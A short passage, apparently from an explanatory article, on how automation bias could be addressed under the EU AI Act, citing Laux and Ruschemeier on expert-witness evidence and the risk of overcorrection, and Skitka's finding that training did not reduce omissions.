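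Enforcement would be difficult because a single bad decision doesn't prove automation bias, and often nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could, for example, check the time stamps on decisions for signs that someone was approving them without paying attention. They also warn that people could overcorrect and reject good output. In a hazard review, this would mean deleting real hazards because a model suggested them.

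They recommend that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias. This may matter because teaching students about the bias did not reduce their omissions in Skitka's second experiment.
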